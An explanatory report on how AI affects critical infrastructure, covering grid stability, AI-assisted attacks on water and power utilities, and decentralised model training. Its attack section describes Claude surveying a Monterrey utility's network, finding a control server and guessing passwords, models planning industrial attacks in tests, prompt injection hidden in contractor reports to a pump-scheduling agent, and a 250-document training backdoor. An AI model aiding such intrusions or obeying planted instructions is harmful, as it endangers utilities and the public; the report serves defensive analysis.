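A large data centre can run on its own generators, but the mobile mast or home router that connects it to a battery may have only a few hours of backup power, or none. Batteries that depend on instructions from a distant model could lose contact just when the grid needs them. The same problem affects a restart after a blackout, when engineers begin with power stations that can start without outside electricity and then reconnect the network piece by piece. If the plan also requires a model in the cloud, they need a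 working data centre and communications before they can restore the power that both may need.

E&E News' *AI boom sparks rare warning of 'significant risks' to grid* reports NERC's warning that training AI models can cause extreme power fluctuations. During training, thousands of processors calculate at the same time and then pause to exchange results, so their power demand rises and falls together. This is the same problem as with the batteries, but inside one building and with a correlation close to 1. In its May alert, NERC therefore asks grid companies to review a site again if its owner converts it, for example from data storage to AI training.

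Reliance on a few cloud companies can turn a local fault into a common-cause failure. In October 2025 a fault in Amazon's northern Virginia cloud region disrupted websites and apps around the world for much of a day. Amazon traced it to a timing error in the automated software that maintains internet addresses. Two programs were carrying out their normal tasks, but one applied an old set of addresses while the other was deleting it, which left an important database service with no address. Amazon did not blame AI, but a utility whose AI ran only in that region could have lost access to it.

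Shared dependence on a model can be hard to notice. Three water utilities might buy pump-scheduling software from three vendors and believe that their systems are independent. If all three vendors adapted the same model, a flaw in it could affect every utility. The vendors might also share a cloud company or a weather forecast. A utility that wants independence has to ask about each of these, because a new vendor may rely on the same ones. Using several models also has drawbacks, since each needs its own testing and the second-best may make more mistakes. Models trained on similar data may even make the same mistakes, so a regulator would learn more by measuring how often two models fail on the same cases than by counting suppliers.

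One advantage of concentration is that a company that hosts a model itself can correct or withdraw it for everyone at once. But a bad update can reach everyone just as quickly. Companies can reduce that risk by sending an update to a small share of users first and waiting long enough for slow faults to appear.

### Agents that comply one by one

In September 2026, researchers at the bank Santander's AI laboratory published a simulation of how a group of AI agents can cause harm when each obeys its own rules (de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero, 2026, *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory*). The 200 simulated agents decided on loan applications from two equally creditworthy groups. One group had shorter credit records, so the agents could estimate its members' creditworthiness less precisely.

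Each agent lowered an applicant's score to allow for uncertainty:

score = estimated creditworthiness − λ × uncertainty

Each agent approved any applicant whose score reached its threshold. The local check was that applicants with the same score, in the same circumstances, received the same decision. The agents subtracted uncertainty when calculating scores, and the group with short records had more of it, so fewer of its members reached the threshold. The agents also became more cautious over time in response to a shared signal about losses. The gap between the groups' approval rates grew from 5 to 41 percentage points, even though every agent passed the local check every time.

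de la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues then added a monitor for the whole population of agents. When the gap exceeded 5 points, it reduced the authority of the most cautious agents and corrected the rest. The gap stayed at about 5.2 points.

The simulation proves that agents can pass every local check and still produce an unacceptable total, but it cannot show how large the gap would be at a real bank. The gap widened largely because the researchers programmed the agents to grow more cautious. Their monitor also measured the gap instantly and perfectly. A real one would have delays and incomplete data, and its corrections would lose the bank some business. The researchers acknowledge these limits and present the work as a case for field trials.

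Their second simulation tested an early warning. One monitor counted forbidden actions, while another compared the agents' overall mix of decisions with the mix their operator expected. When behaviour changed in harmless ways before becoming harmful, the second monitor typically gave 65 steps' warning, compared with 12 for the first. The researchers had built the scenario so that harmless changes came first, which favours the second monitor. That monitor can also miss harm that leaves the mix unchanged. For example, a battery company that tracked only its fleet's total daily charging would not notice if every battery started charging at the same second.

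### Would decentralised control be safer?

Supporters of decentralised control point out that a central controller is a single point of failure. If one model ran every battery in a region, a fault or a broken connection could disable all of them. Local controllers can keep working without a central one. A hospital with solar panels, batteries and its own controller can disconnect from a failing grid and supply its own power until the grid recovers.

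The Iberian blackout partly supports this argument. The rest of Europe's grid had no significant disturbance once the lines to Spain had opened, so the ability to disconnect protected millions of people. Local islands also helped to restore power. Power Peak Digest reports that eight were running in Spain by 15:30, each built around power stations that could start without the grid. Portugal had its full transmission network back shortly after midnight and Spain by 4 a.m. But grid operators ran the restoration, some early attempts failed, and reconnecting the islands required coordination. The blackout is therefore good evidence for having islands but only weak evidence for leaving them to local AI.

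When the data centres in Virginia switched to their own generators, each became an island that kept running, as its owner had intended, but their combined departure from the grid caused the disturbance. A grid can probably cope with a few hospitals leaving at once, but not with a large share of its customers doing so during every minor fault.

Decentralised control also makes it harder to measure the combined effect of many batteries. A central operator can add up what its batteries are doing and delay some of them. If the batteries belong to thousands of owners who each run their own agent, perhaps nobody has the figures or the authority to do this. Agents might coordinate better if they negotiate with one another, or they might copy one another's mistakes.

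Equipment with many different owners can still respond the same way. Inverters at wind and solar plants on PJM's grid had been disconnecting during minor disturbances, so in 2019 PJM and its members approved voluntary guidelines asking such plants to stay connected. Following these ride-through guidelines makes equipment more alike, but in a way that helps the grid. A shared rule is dangerous when it doesn't fit the emergency, as with the Iberian defence plans, which were designed for a shortage of power when the problem was high voltage.

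A mixed arrangement seems safer than either extreme. The regional operator would limit and measure the total, while local controllers would follow a simple rule if they lost contact. Controllers that respond to prices could each wait a random time before acting. If 10,000 batteries spread a combined 100 MW change in output evenly over ten minutes, the grid has to absorb only 10 MW a minute. Batteries that respond to a sudden fall in frequency should not wait, because a delay could allow the cascade they are meant to prevent.

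The operator could also limit how much equipment any one model controls. If the grid can absorb a sudden change of 1,000 MW and each battery can shift 10 kW, the limit would be 100,000 batteries per model, or fewer if the same model also runs other equipment. To enforce this limit, the operator would need to know which model each battery uses. A company that manages a fleet could report this, but families who download a model and run it at home might not know its name.

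## How does AI change attacks on infrastructure?

The failures described so far were accidents, but an attacker could cause many of them on purpose. AI reduces the skill and time an attacker needs, an effect investigators documented in 2026, mostly in the early stages of attacks. An AI system with authority inside a utility also gives attackers a new target, though public accounts of that year's main incidents do not describe an attack on a utility's own AI.

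### Knowledge that used to be rare

Breaking into an office network and damaging a plant take different skills. An intruder who reaches a water plant's controllers still has to learn what each one does and which settings are dangerous. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) treats this knowledge as the main barrier to destructive attacks. A security executive told Sabin, in *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (2026), that attackers might once have needed to buy the same devices or study the manuals. Attackers can now get much of this knowledge by asking a language model.

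In the clearest real case, an unknown attacker broke into the office network of the water and drainage utility in Monterrey, Mexico, in January 2026. The research firm Gambit Security later recovered the attacker's files, and the industrial security company Dragos analysed more than 350 of them, mostly scripts written by AI. According to Dragos' *AI in the Breach*, the attacker used Anthropic's Claude to plan the intrusion and write the tools, and OpenAI's GPT models to process the data collected.

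The attacker showed no real knowledge of industrial equipment and had not set out to target it. While surveying the office network, Claude found a server that connected that network to the plant's control systems. It identified the server as a valuable target, looked for a way in and then tried a long list of likely passwords. None worked, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached the control systems.

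The techniques were all publicly known, but Claude produced tools in hours that would normally take days or weeks to build. Dragos also reports that it has not seen attackers use AI to disrupt industrial systems autonomously, and it considers some of the public discussion hype. At Monterrey, AI led an attacker with no evident industrial background to a control system, but the attacker could not log in because the password was not on the list of those tried.

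### Tests of what AI can do

Axios reported a broader test in October 2026. Frenos, a cybersecurity company, asked ten AI models to plan attacks on industrial systems such as the software that monitors water treatment. The study included nearly 17,000 tests, of which 2,520 required a complete attack plan. Sabin (2026), in *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems*, gives these success rates:

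| Models | Complete plans that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Three best performers | About 90% |
| Three models that Frenos considered to be at the frontier | 17.9% to 31.9% |
| Best foreign open-weight model | 36.2% |
| Best US open-weight model | 5.2% |

Frenos did not name the models, so outsiders cannot tell whether the weaker ones lacked the skill or refused the task.

The task was much easier than attacking a real utility. The models were given information about their targets and had to put the steps of an attack together, but they did not have to avoid detection or make the plan work on live equipment. A 90% success rate at planning therefore does not mean that a real attack would have a 90% chance of stopping a water works. But Frenos used a fairly simple setup, and its co-founder Harry Thomas said better supporting tools could have raised the scores.

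A low success rate per attempt may also understate the risk. If a model has a 36% chance of producing a good plan on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it has about an 89% chance of producing at least one in five attempts. An inexperienced attacker would still have to recognise which plan was good, and trying all five on a real plant might alert its operators.

*AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) describes a test in which Booz Allen, a consultancy, let AI models act in an isolated industrial laboratory. The models met every objective in eight scenarios and moved physical equipment. Starting from a breach at the edge of the network, they reached the control network in just over 16 minutes. These results are stronger evidence of ability than a written plan, but they do not show how often the models would succeed against a utility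 whose staff were watching for them.

Researchers at the security company Forescout used Claude to adapt a known attack on one industrial controller to another model from the same manufacturer. The work took hours, cost hundreds of dollars and left the device unusable, according to Kovacs (2026), in *Porting a PLC Exploit With AI Takes Hours and Hundreds of Dollars*. A broken controller is of little use to someone who wants quiet control of a plant, but it might satisfy a saboteur, and a government could easily afford the cost.

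Attackers with more money can also buy better performance. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, a paper from Britain's AI Security Institute, tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on a simulated office network and a simulated industrial control system. Each tenfold increase in the computing power a model could use while working brought a similar gain in performance, and the institute saw no plateau. A test on a small budget may therefore understate what a well-funded attacker could do.

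### The attacks of 2026

| Target | Reported effect | Was AI use shown? |
|---|---|---|
| Monterrey water utility, January | Attacker breached the office network but not the controls | Yes, by recovered files |
| US water, energy and government controllers, from March | Some disruption and financial loss | No |
| US water systems, July | Lost pressure, flooding, boil-water notices | No, only suspected |
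| British power plant, July | Four-day shutdown | No, only suspected |
| Siemens controllers in the US, August | Reconnaissance and testing | Yes, according to five US agencies |
| German substations, September | 4,200 MW of capacity offline | No |

The campaign that began in March shows how much attackers can do with ordinary tools. In *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), the FBI, CISA and five other US agencies attribute it to a group linked to Iran. The attackers used the manufacturers' own software to connect to poorly protected controllers over the internet. At one site they loaded a program that kept the equipment running but overrode the instructions that held it within safe limits. They also disabled alarms and automatic shutdowns, so a plant could become dangerous while operators saw nothing unusual.

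*CISA Warns Water Utilities* (Paganini, 2026) reports that attackers hit more than 100 internet-exposed systems in the US water sector in July. Many were controllers connected directly to mobile modems, with no firewall. The attacks affected more than 30 water systems in Minnesota alone. The worst hit was probably Braham, a town of about 1,700 people, where attackers took the treatment plant and well offline and crews restored them by hand, according to TechRadar's *Hackers are going after our water now*.

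An analyst at WaterISAC, the water sector's information-sharing body, called the methods unsophisticated. Many of the controllers had weak passwords or none. US intelligence officials thought Iran was probably responsible in Minnesota but were not certain, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Several states report cyberattacks as spy agencies suspect Iran is targeting water* (2026). President Trump blamed the state government instead.

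The suspicion that AI was involved comes largely from a later warning by NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026). It describes attackers using AI to write scripts disguised as legitimate monitoring tools. The agencies thought the attackers were probably preparing to cause disruption later. In *U.S. agencies report cybercriminals used AI-generated code to crack Siemens PLCs*, Siemens told Smart Industry that the warning involved no new flaws in its controllers.

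The Center for AI Safety's *AI is assisting cyberattacks* links this warning to the attacks in the US and Britain. The link is plausible but weak, because the agencies did not name the attackers and warned about Siemens equipment, whereas press reports on the July water attacks mostly concerned Rockwell Automation controllers.

The Telegraph reported that Iran-backed hackers had shut down the British power plant without affecting the country's wider electricity supply. One expert told Sabin with "medium confidence" that the same group was behind the British and American attacks. The type of plant and the devices the hackers reached remain unknown, so nobody outside the investigation can judge whether AI made a difference.

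### Homemade rockets in Germany

The largest loss of generating capacity in these incidents required no hacking. On the morning of 1 September 2026, someone fired conductive material at high-voltage lines beside the Jänschwalde coal plant in eastern Germany, causing two short circuits that temporarily shut down one generating unit. That evening, a short circuit near Bergheim, west of Cologne, took five coal units offline. ABC News' *German authorities probe suspected sabotage after 2 power substation disruptions* reports that officials called it deliberate. *Germany* (Connor, 2026) reports that a week later police arrested a 48-year-old man on suspicion of using homemade rockets and wire in a campaign against fossil fuels.

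The five units could generate 4,200 MW together but were supplying only about 3,000 MW at the time, according to Großwald's *Two Grid-Sabotage Attacks in Twelve Hours Hit Turnow-Preilack and Bergheim*. The continental European grid keeps reserves for a sudden loss of about that size. The grid operator Amprion said in a statement quoted in Chronicle.lu's *German power grid under fresh sabotage attack police say* (2026) that supply and stability held throughout.

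An earlier attack in Berlin, in January, had worse effects on customers. Arsonists burned high-voltage cables, and three days later about 24,700 households and 1,120 businesses still had no electricity, according to DW's *German prosecutors open terror probe into Berlin blackout* (2026). The Berlin attack took out far less power than the one at Bergheim, but electricity presumably couldn't reach those customers by another route.

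AI's main effect may be to let one group attack more places at once. An attacker working online can reach a hundred small utilities in a month, and AI could make it practical to tailor the attack to each one. Physical sabotage can do more damage than any AI-assisted attack on a utility reported so far, but it requires somebody to travel to each site and risk arrest.

### When the utility's own AI is the target

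If a water utility uses an AI agent to schedule its pumps, and the agent reads maintenance reports from contractors, an attacker can hide an instruction in one of those reports. This is called prompt injection. Language models receive instructions and information as the same kind of text, so the agent may treat the hidden instruction as a command from its owner. The attacker does not need to log in to a controller, because the agent already has permission to change the pumps. A system that only gives advice offers some protection, since the attacker must also mislead the person who acts on it. If the agent acts alone, the permission limits described earlier would restrict the damage.

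An attacker can manipulate a controller with false data, without giving it any instructions. If a full tank appears half empty, a properly working controller will keep filling it. A statistical monitor like the one in the acetone plant might miss this, because an attacker who controls several readings could make them agree with one another.

The attackers in the March campaign had already altered the data on operators' screens. An AI assistant using the same data would probably report that all was well, and operators might mistake this for independent confirmation. Reading a gauge on the tank itself would be a much better check.

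Attackers could also tamper with a model before a utility buys it. BlueDot Impact's *How AI could enable critical infrastructure collapse* cites research involving AISI in which 250 malicious training documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger in models of every size tested, up to 13 billion parameters. The trigger only made the models produce gibberish, and making a model mishandle a pump on command would be harder. Still, if many utilities relied on the same compromised model, the same flaw could cause failures at all of them (a common-cause failure).

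Attacks on AI tools rank low in NERC's survey, but they are likely to rank higher as utilities give these tools more authority. An attacker gains much more by deceiving an agent that can open valves at every pumping station in a city than by deceiving an assistant that summarises procedures.

### Do defenders gain as much?

AI also gives defenders new abilities. *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* (Alspach, 2026) cites security experts who say AI could help protect industrial systems that have long been too specialised to attract much attention from security companies. A small utility might use AI to list its devices, explain an old controller's program or turn a government warning into a short list of tasks for its technician. AI can also monitor network traffic for unusual activity, which matters more if an intruder needs only hours to find the control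 systems.

Companies that host AI models can look for misuse and close an attacker's account, but they cannot do this once somebody has downloaded an open-weight model. In Frenos's test, the best foreign open-weight model produced complete plans more often than the three models Frenos classed as frontier.

Finding a weakness helps defenders only if somebody can repair it. A waterworks cannot simply switch off its controllers to install an update, and even testing the controllers may disrupt service. Small utilities often leave security settings to contractors, some of whom keep default passwords. CISA found that attackers were reaching equipment through mobile modems that staff, vendors or contractors had installed without documenting them. Only about 420 of the roughly 151,000 US water plants take part in WaterISAC, the sector's group for sharing threat information.

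Money and politics slow repairs further. In 2023 the EPA tried to require cybersecurity audits of water utilities but withdrew the policy after three states and some industry groups sued. The mayor of Braham argues that states demand upgrades without paying for them. ASIS International's *OT Experts Call For More Controls* quotes a proposal for at least $3 billion in new federal grants to state and local governments, partly to replace old water controls.

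A simple model shows how slow repairs interact with faster attacks. Suppose a utility installs updates every T months, and attackers need d months to exploit a newly published flaw. If flaws appear at random times and d is no longer than T, the average time during which attackers can use each one is

average exposure = (T − d)² / 2T

If attackers need three months to exploit a new flaw, a utility that updates once a year is exposed for about 3.4 months per flaw on average. If AI reduces the attackers' time to almost nothing, the exposure rises to six months. A utility that updates every month has no exposure in the first case, because it always installs the update before attackers are ready, but has two weeks in the second. Monthly updates would still be far better than annual ones, but they would no longer give complete protection. This calculation does not apply to a controller without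 a password, which attackers can use at any time.

### Protections that do not depend on the attacker

Utilities first need to take controllers off the public internet. In its July bulletin, CISA (2026) recommends putting any necessary remote access behind a secure gateway, replacing default passwords and accepting connections only from known computers. These steps would probably have prevented most of the July attacks, and they also make AI-assisted attacks harder. Utilities also need to search for forgotten modems, since a secure gateway is of little use if a contractor has left another way in.

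Some physical protections work without having to detect an attack or identify the attacker. Certain Rockwell controllers have a switch that staff can set to "run" to block remote changes to the program, and an attacker cannot move the switch over the internet. The separate float switch suggested earlier as a precaution against a stuck sensor also works if somebody has disabled the controller's alarms.

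Other measures shorten the disruption when an attack succeeds. A clean copy of each controller's program lets staff restore the controller after a lockout. Spare equipment and rehearsed repairs help after a cyberattack, a fire or an ordinary breakdown. The Insider describes both as essential to resilience after the German sabotage.

Staff also need to be able to run the plant by hand for as long as repairs take. The IT Nerd (2026), in *New report urges stronger OT security*, reports that only 15% of respondents to a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, said their organisations could fully do this for more than 48 hours. Braham recovered because it had crews who could restart the plant manually. A utility that uses autonomous AI to reduce its staff may save money but lack those crews when it needs them.

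## How are models trained without a central data centre?

The open-weight models that attackers can download come mostly from companies with large data centres. A few start-ups are trying to train such models without a central data centre, by combining machines that belong to many owners and communicate over the internet. In March 2026 one of them announced a model with 72 billion parameters that performed about as well as a model Meta released in 2023. The method works, but the leading companies train with thousands of times more computing power.

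### Why ordinary training needs fast links

A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of text. When many machines train one model, each usually holds a full copy and reads a different share of the text. After each batch of text, each machine calculates a gradient, a list of how much to change each parameter to improve the predictions. The machines average their gradients and make the same change to every copy before starting the next step. A gradient contains one number per parameter, so the machines must send more data at each step when the model is larger.

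Data centres have special high-speed links for this exchange. In *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), the research group Epoch AI works out how long it would take over home connections, which typically upload about 60 megabits a second. Its example is DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters. If each number takes 32 bits, and every machine has to send one gradient and receive another, then

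time per update = 2 × 671 billion × 32 bits ÷ 60 million bits per second ≈ 8 days

Training on 14.8 trillion tokens takes about 235,000 updates, so the full run would last about 5,000 years. To keep each exchange under ten minutes, the developers would have to limit the model to about 600 million parameters.

### Training apart, then averaging

The best-known remedy is to communicate less often. In *DiLoCo* (2023), short for distributed low-communication training, each site trains alone for hundreds of steps between exchanges. One round works like this:

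1. Every site starts from the same parameters, θ.
2. Each site trains its own copy for H steps on its own share of the text. Site m ends with the parameters θₘ.
3. Each site calculates how far its copy has moved, Δₘ = θ − θₘ, and sends the result.
4. The sites average these changes: Δ = (Δ₁ + … + Δ_M) ÷ M, where M is the number of sites.
5. They apply the average to θ, and every site starts the next round from the new parameters.

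The last step usually includes momentum, which carries over part of the movement from earlier rounds:

v = μ × (previous v) + Δ

new θ = θ − η × (Δ + μ × v)

In *DiLoCo* the preferred settings were η = 0.7 and μ = 0.9. Suppose one parameter starts the first round at 1.00, and two sites move it to 0.90 and 0.94. Averaging the copies would give 0.92, a change of 0.08. With momentum, the new value is about 0.89, slightly further from the start than either site moved it. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, note that using momentum gives a much better model than plain averaging.

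With 500 steps between exchanges, the 5,000 years of communication in Epoch AI's example would shrink to about ten years. Each site also keeps a running record of its recent gradients to guide its own training. Sharing that record would triple the data sent, and *DiLoCo* found no significant improvement from doing so.

The copies drift apart while they train separately, so averaging them loses some of what each has learned. Epoch AI considers this loss small when the copies train separately for 500 steps, but it grows with the number of sites. Using results from *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025), Epoch AI estimates that going from one site to eight wastes about a third of the computing. If every further eightfold increase had the same effect, a run with 10,000 sites would need about six times as much computing as a data centre to produce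 an equally good model. Nobody has tested the method near that scale.

Other evidence suggests that training across eight sites wastes less computing. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) describes earlier results in which up to eight copies predicted text as well as an ordinarily trained model. Douillard and colleagues also found similar test scores with eight copies, for models of up to 9 billion parameters. Test scores are fairly noisy, however, so a moderate waste of computing might not show up in them.

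### Sending less, and sending it in the background

Sites can also compress what they send. They can round each number to fewer bits, or send only the largest changes. Both discard information, so each site saves whatever it left out and adds it to the next round's change. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, give the rule for this error correction:

sent = rounded largest values of (β × leftover + change)

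new leftover = β × leftover + change − sent

Suppose a parameter changes by 0.3 every round, but only values of about 1 or more are large enough to send. With β = 0.95, the running total grows from 0.30 to 0.59, then 0.86 and 1.11, so the site sends it in the fourth round. Without the running total, the site would never send this small but persistent change.

Lidin and colleagues divided the changes into blocks of 4,096 values and sent only the 64 largest from each. Each value took 2 bits, plus 12 bits to record its place in the block, so a block needed 896 bits instead of 131,072, or 146 times less. Lidin and colleagues report that this kind of compression produces better models than plain DiLoCo, but Epoch AI expects most such techniques to make models moderately worse.

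Sites can also save time by communicating while they train. A later version of DiLoCo divides the model into fragments and exchanges them in turn, so each site can keep training while a fragment is in transit. The averaged fragment arrives a few steps late, but a short delay makes little difference to quality. When the start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, its machines stopped for seven or eight minutes to exchange results after every 38 minutes of computing. Epoch AI estimates that the model could have been twice as large if training had continued during these exchanges.

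Douillard and colleagues' version also lets fast sites continue without waiting for slow or broken ones. A central program merges whatever updates have arrived, and a failed site catches up when it returns. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year, the system used 88% of its capacity for useful work, compared with 58% for the ordinary method, and test scores were about the same.

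In a test with two types of chip running at different speeds, however, the average score on image tasks fell from 37.6 to 25.7 when the central program went ahead as soon as one site had reported, without waiting for the others. A short grace period brought the score back to 37.0. Google owned all the machines in these experiments, so this was distributed rather than decentralised training, but the start-ups use many of the same techniques.

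### Splitting one model between machines

DiLoCo requires every site to hold the whole model. At 16 bits each, 72 billion parameters take up 144 gigabytes of memory, and training needs more. A good home graphics card has 24 or 32 gigabytes. The alternative is to give each machine a few of the model's layers. Text passes through the machines in order, and the corrections pass back through them.

The machines then have to communicate constantly, but this is less of a problem for larger models. Doubling the width of the layers doubles the data passing between machines but quadruples the calculations, so communication takes up a smaller share of the time. The start-up Pluralis compressed the data by up to 100 times and trained a model with 8 billion parameters this way, and later one with 7.5 billion on volunteers' machines.

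Macrocosmos, another start-up, made the largest published attempt to train a split model. Cruz's *Orion-100B* reports that the company split each of three copies of a 100-billion-parameter model among 16 processors, spread over five US data centres. Compression reduced each transfer from 140.6 to 2.2 megabytes. While training, the system ran at about 65% of the speed Cruz expected from the same processors in one building.

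Macrocosmos stopped the run after two days and 1.1 billion tokens to save money. Cruz calls the compression lossless, but a run this short can't show whether the finished model would be worse. At its average speed of 9,000 tokens a second, the system would need almost four years to process the 1.1 trillion tokens that Covenant-72B was trained on. The company also rented and controlled all 48 processors, and has not yet shown that the system works at this size on strangers' machines.

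Cruz's strongest argument is cost. A participant could join with one processor for $1.25 an hour, and a full copy of the model would cost about $20 an hour, compared with $50 for one participant's equipment in Covenant-72B. But Covenant-72B's chips are much newer and faster, so they may still provide more training per dollar. Cruz hopes to use idle machines that owners rent at discounts of up to 90%, which would make the system more competitive on cost if it can cope with losing them at short notice.

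### Reinforcement learning at a distance

After a model has learned to predict text, developers often improve its reasoning through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Generating the attempts takes much of the time. It needs little communication, because a site only has to download the latest model and send back its attempts, so reinforcement learning is easier to spread over the internet than ordinary training.

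Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2 without a central data centre, using more than 800 machines to improve an existing 32-billion-parameter model. The machines generating attempts at problems used about four times as much computing power as those updating the model. Sites in such a system typically work with a copy of the model that is two to five updates old, so that they do not have to wait for each new version.

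The model therefore learns partly from attempts that its latest version might not have made. The training machines must also reprocess each attempt with the current parameters, which uses more computing. Epoch AI gives no figure for the loss of quality. Prime Intellect trained the larger INTELLECT-3 centrally, which suggests a data centre is still more convenient when a developer can get one.

### What Covenant-72B achieved

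Covenant-72B is the best evidence so far that strangers can train a fairly large model together. The 72-billion-parameter model was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. At least 70 participants contributed, but on average only 17 took part in each round. In a round, each participant trained alone for 20 minutes and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging results, so the machines were computing about 94.5% of the time. The figure for INTELLECT-1, a much smaller model, was about 82%.

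Each participant needed at least eight Nvidia B200 processors, which are among the most powerful chips on the market and are not found in ordinary home computers. The connections may also have been unusually fast. Lidin and colleagues assume download speeds of up to 500 megabits a second. With their compression, one update is about 2 gigabytes, so fetching updates from 19 other participants would take ten minutes at that speed, or about 75 seconds at 500 megabytes a second. The paper may therefore have confused bits with bytes. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) describes the participants as using home internet connections, which seems unlikely.

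The project ran on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays contributors in its own cryptocurrency. Anyone with suitable equipment could join, so the project needed a way to reject people who sent useless updates to collect the payment. It used a scoring system called Gauntlet, which *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (2025) introduced. In each round, a program called the validator does the following:

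1. It checks that each participant is active and that their copy matches the shared model.
2. It applies some participants' updates to the model and measures whether predictions improve on a small sample of text.
3. It repeats the measurement on text that the participant was supposed to train on. If the update helps more with random text, the participant gets a negative score, because they may have copied someone else's work.
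4. It combines these results with past performance and selects up to 20 updates.

The system also scales each update against the median size so that no single participant can dominate the average. These checks measure whether an update is useful, but not whether it is safe. A participant could perhaps improve the model's predictions while planting a hidden trigger like those earlier researchers created with 250 malicious documents.

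The team also had to guide the run. It changed the training schedule to reach its target number of tokens after fewer participants joined than expected, and reduced the size of the shared updates when progress levelled off near the end. A network can spread its computing over many owners and still depend on one team to notice such problems.

The table below compares the results with those of other models, using figures from Lidin and colleagues. Computing is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations in training, and is estimated using the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, on which guessing scores 25%. HellaSwag is a test in which the model chooses the most plausible continuation of a passage.

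| Model | Where it was trained | Tokens | Computing (FLOP) | MMLU | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1, 10B | Internet, chosen participants | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | 32.7% | 70.3% |
| Psyche Consilience, 40B | Internet, chosen participants | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | 24.2% | 63.7% |
| Covenant-72B | Internet, open to anyone | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 67.1% | 80.6% |
| LLM360 K2, 65B | Data centre | 1.4 trillion | 5.5 × 10²³ | 65.5% | 82.9% |
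| LLaMA-2-70B | Data centre | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²³ | 65.6% | 84.3% |

Covenant-72B scored slightly higher than the two data-centre models on MMLU and slightly lower on HellaSwag, and was trained with less computation than either. But the models were trained on different text, and better text could have made up for performance lost through compression and averaging. A fair test would be to train the same model on the same text in a data centre, which would be expensive at this size.

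The data-centre models in the table are also several years old. Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, writes in the newsletter *ImportAI 449* that Covenant-72B would have pleased users in 2023 or 2024 but is "a bit old fashioned in 2026".

Other projects have announced larger models. 0G's *DiLoCoX* claims that the company trained a 107-billion-parameter model over ordinary one-gigabit connections in 2025, months before Covenant-72B. In *Bittensor This Week*, Victor reports a demonstration with 176 billion parameters on four machines. However, the number of parameters indicates little about how much training a model received. Orion-100B is larger than Covenant-72B, but its two-day run used about 700 times less computing.

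### What happened to the trillion-parameter model

The team behind Covenant-72B left Bittensor in April 2026 after a dispute over who controlled the network. BlockEden.xyz reported that its successor, Teutonic, had publicly committed to training a trillion-parameter model in mid-to-late May. *Teutonic Is Live. Const Is Cooking* (2026), from the Bittensor news site TAO Daily, described a more gradual plan to train models of about 1, 10 and 100 billion parameters first.

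By August, Teutonic had finished only the second of these steps. dendriteholdings' *Teutonic-I 10B* describes the resulting model, which is marketed as having 10 billion parameters but has 8.6 billion, less than 1% of the trillion-parameter goal. A second TAO Daily article, *Teutonic (SN3) Is Cooking a 24B Looped Transformer*, reported work on a 24-billion-parameter design. greyAll's *Teutonic-II 110B Genesis*, a copy of a model page stored in August, describes a successor with 110 billion parameters. Training had not begun, so its parameters were still random numbers.

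Teutonic also replaced averaging everyone's work with a contest. Each participant takes the current best model, trains it further by any method, and submits the result. The organisers test both versions on the same text, and the new one replaces the old only if its predictions are better by a set margin that is very unlikely to be due to chance. Between 2 June and 10 August, 203 of 2,163 challenges produced a new best model.

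This makes communication easy, since participants only exchange finished models. But each challenger must be able to train the whole model alone. That is manageable with 8.6 billion parameters, but a trillion would require a large cluster, which defeats the purpose of pooling small ones. Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)*, criticised an earlier Bittensor contest for the same reason, and added that giving the whole reward to the winner encouraged participants to hoard their models. They were promoting a rival design, but the objection seems sound.

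The contest may still have produced a good small model. Teutonic-I scored 75.3% on MMLU, compared with 67.1% for the much larger Covenant-72B. Better training text could explain the higher score, but so could test questions in the training data. The model's page does not identify its 12 datasets or show whether anyone checked them for test questions. It also leaves out details outsiders would need to repeat the tests exactly.

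### Could decentralised training catch up?

In December 2025 Epoch AI found that the computing used in the largest decentralised training runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with about fivefold for the most advanced models. The largest decentralised runs still used roughly a thousandth as much computing as models such as xAI's Grok 4. If both trends continued, the gap would close in about five and a half years. Epoch AI concluded that training the most advanced models over the internet was probably technically feasible, but that decentralised projects were unlikely to gather enough computing power this decade.

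The gap has probably widened since then. Covenant-72B used about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, which is within the range Epoch AI had already given for the largest decentralised runs. Twenty-fold growth in a year would have produced a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP by December 2026. None of the completed runs described above comes close, although Teutonic has not published its total. If the frontier kept growing fivefold while decentralised runs stayed about the same size, the gap is now closer to 5,000-fold. Companies rarely disclose how much computing they use, so this estimate is rough.

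Epoch AI may also have overestimated the speed of the network that trained Covenant-72B. It estimated 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP a second, about 300 times slower than a frontier data centre. Under Lidin and colleagues' settings, 20 participants would process about 236 million tokens in a 21-minute round. For a model of this size, that would be about 8 × 10¹⁶ FLOP a second, nearly 4,000 times slower than the data centre.

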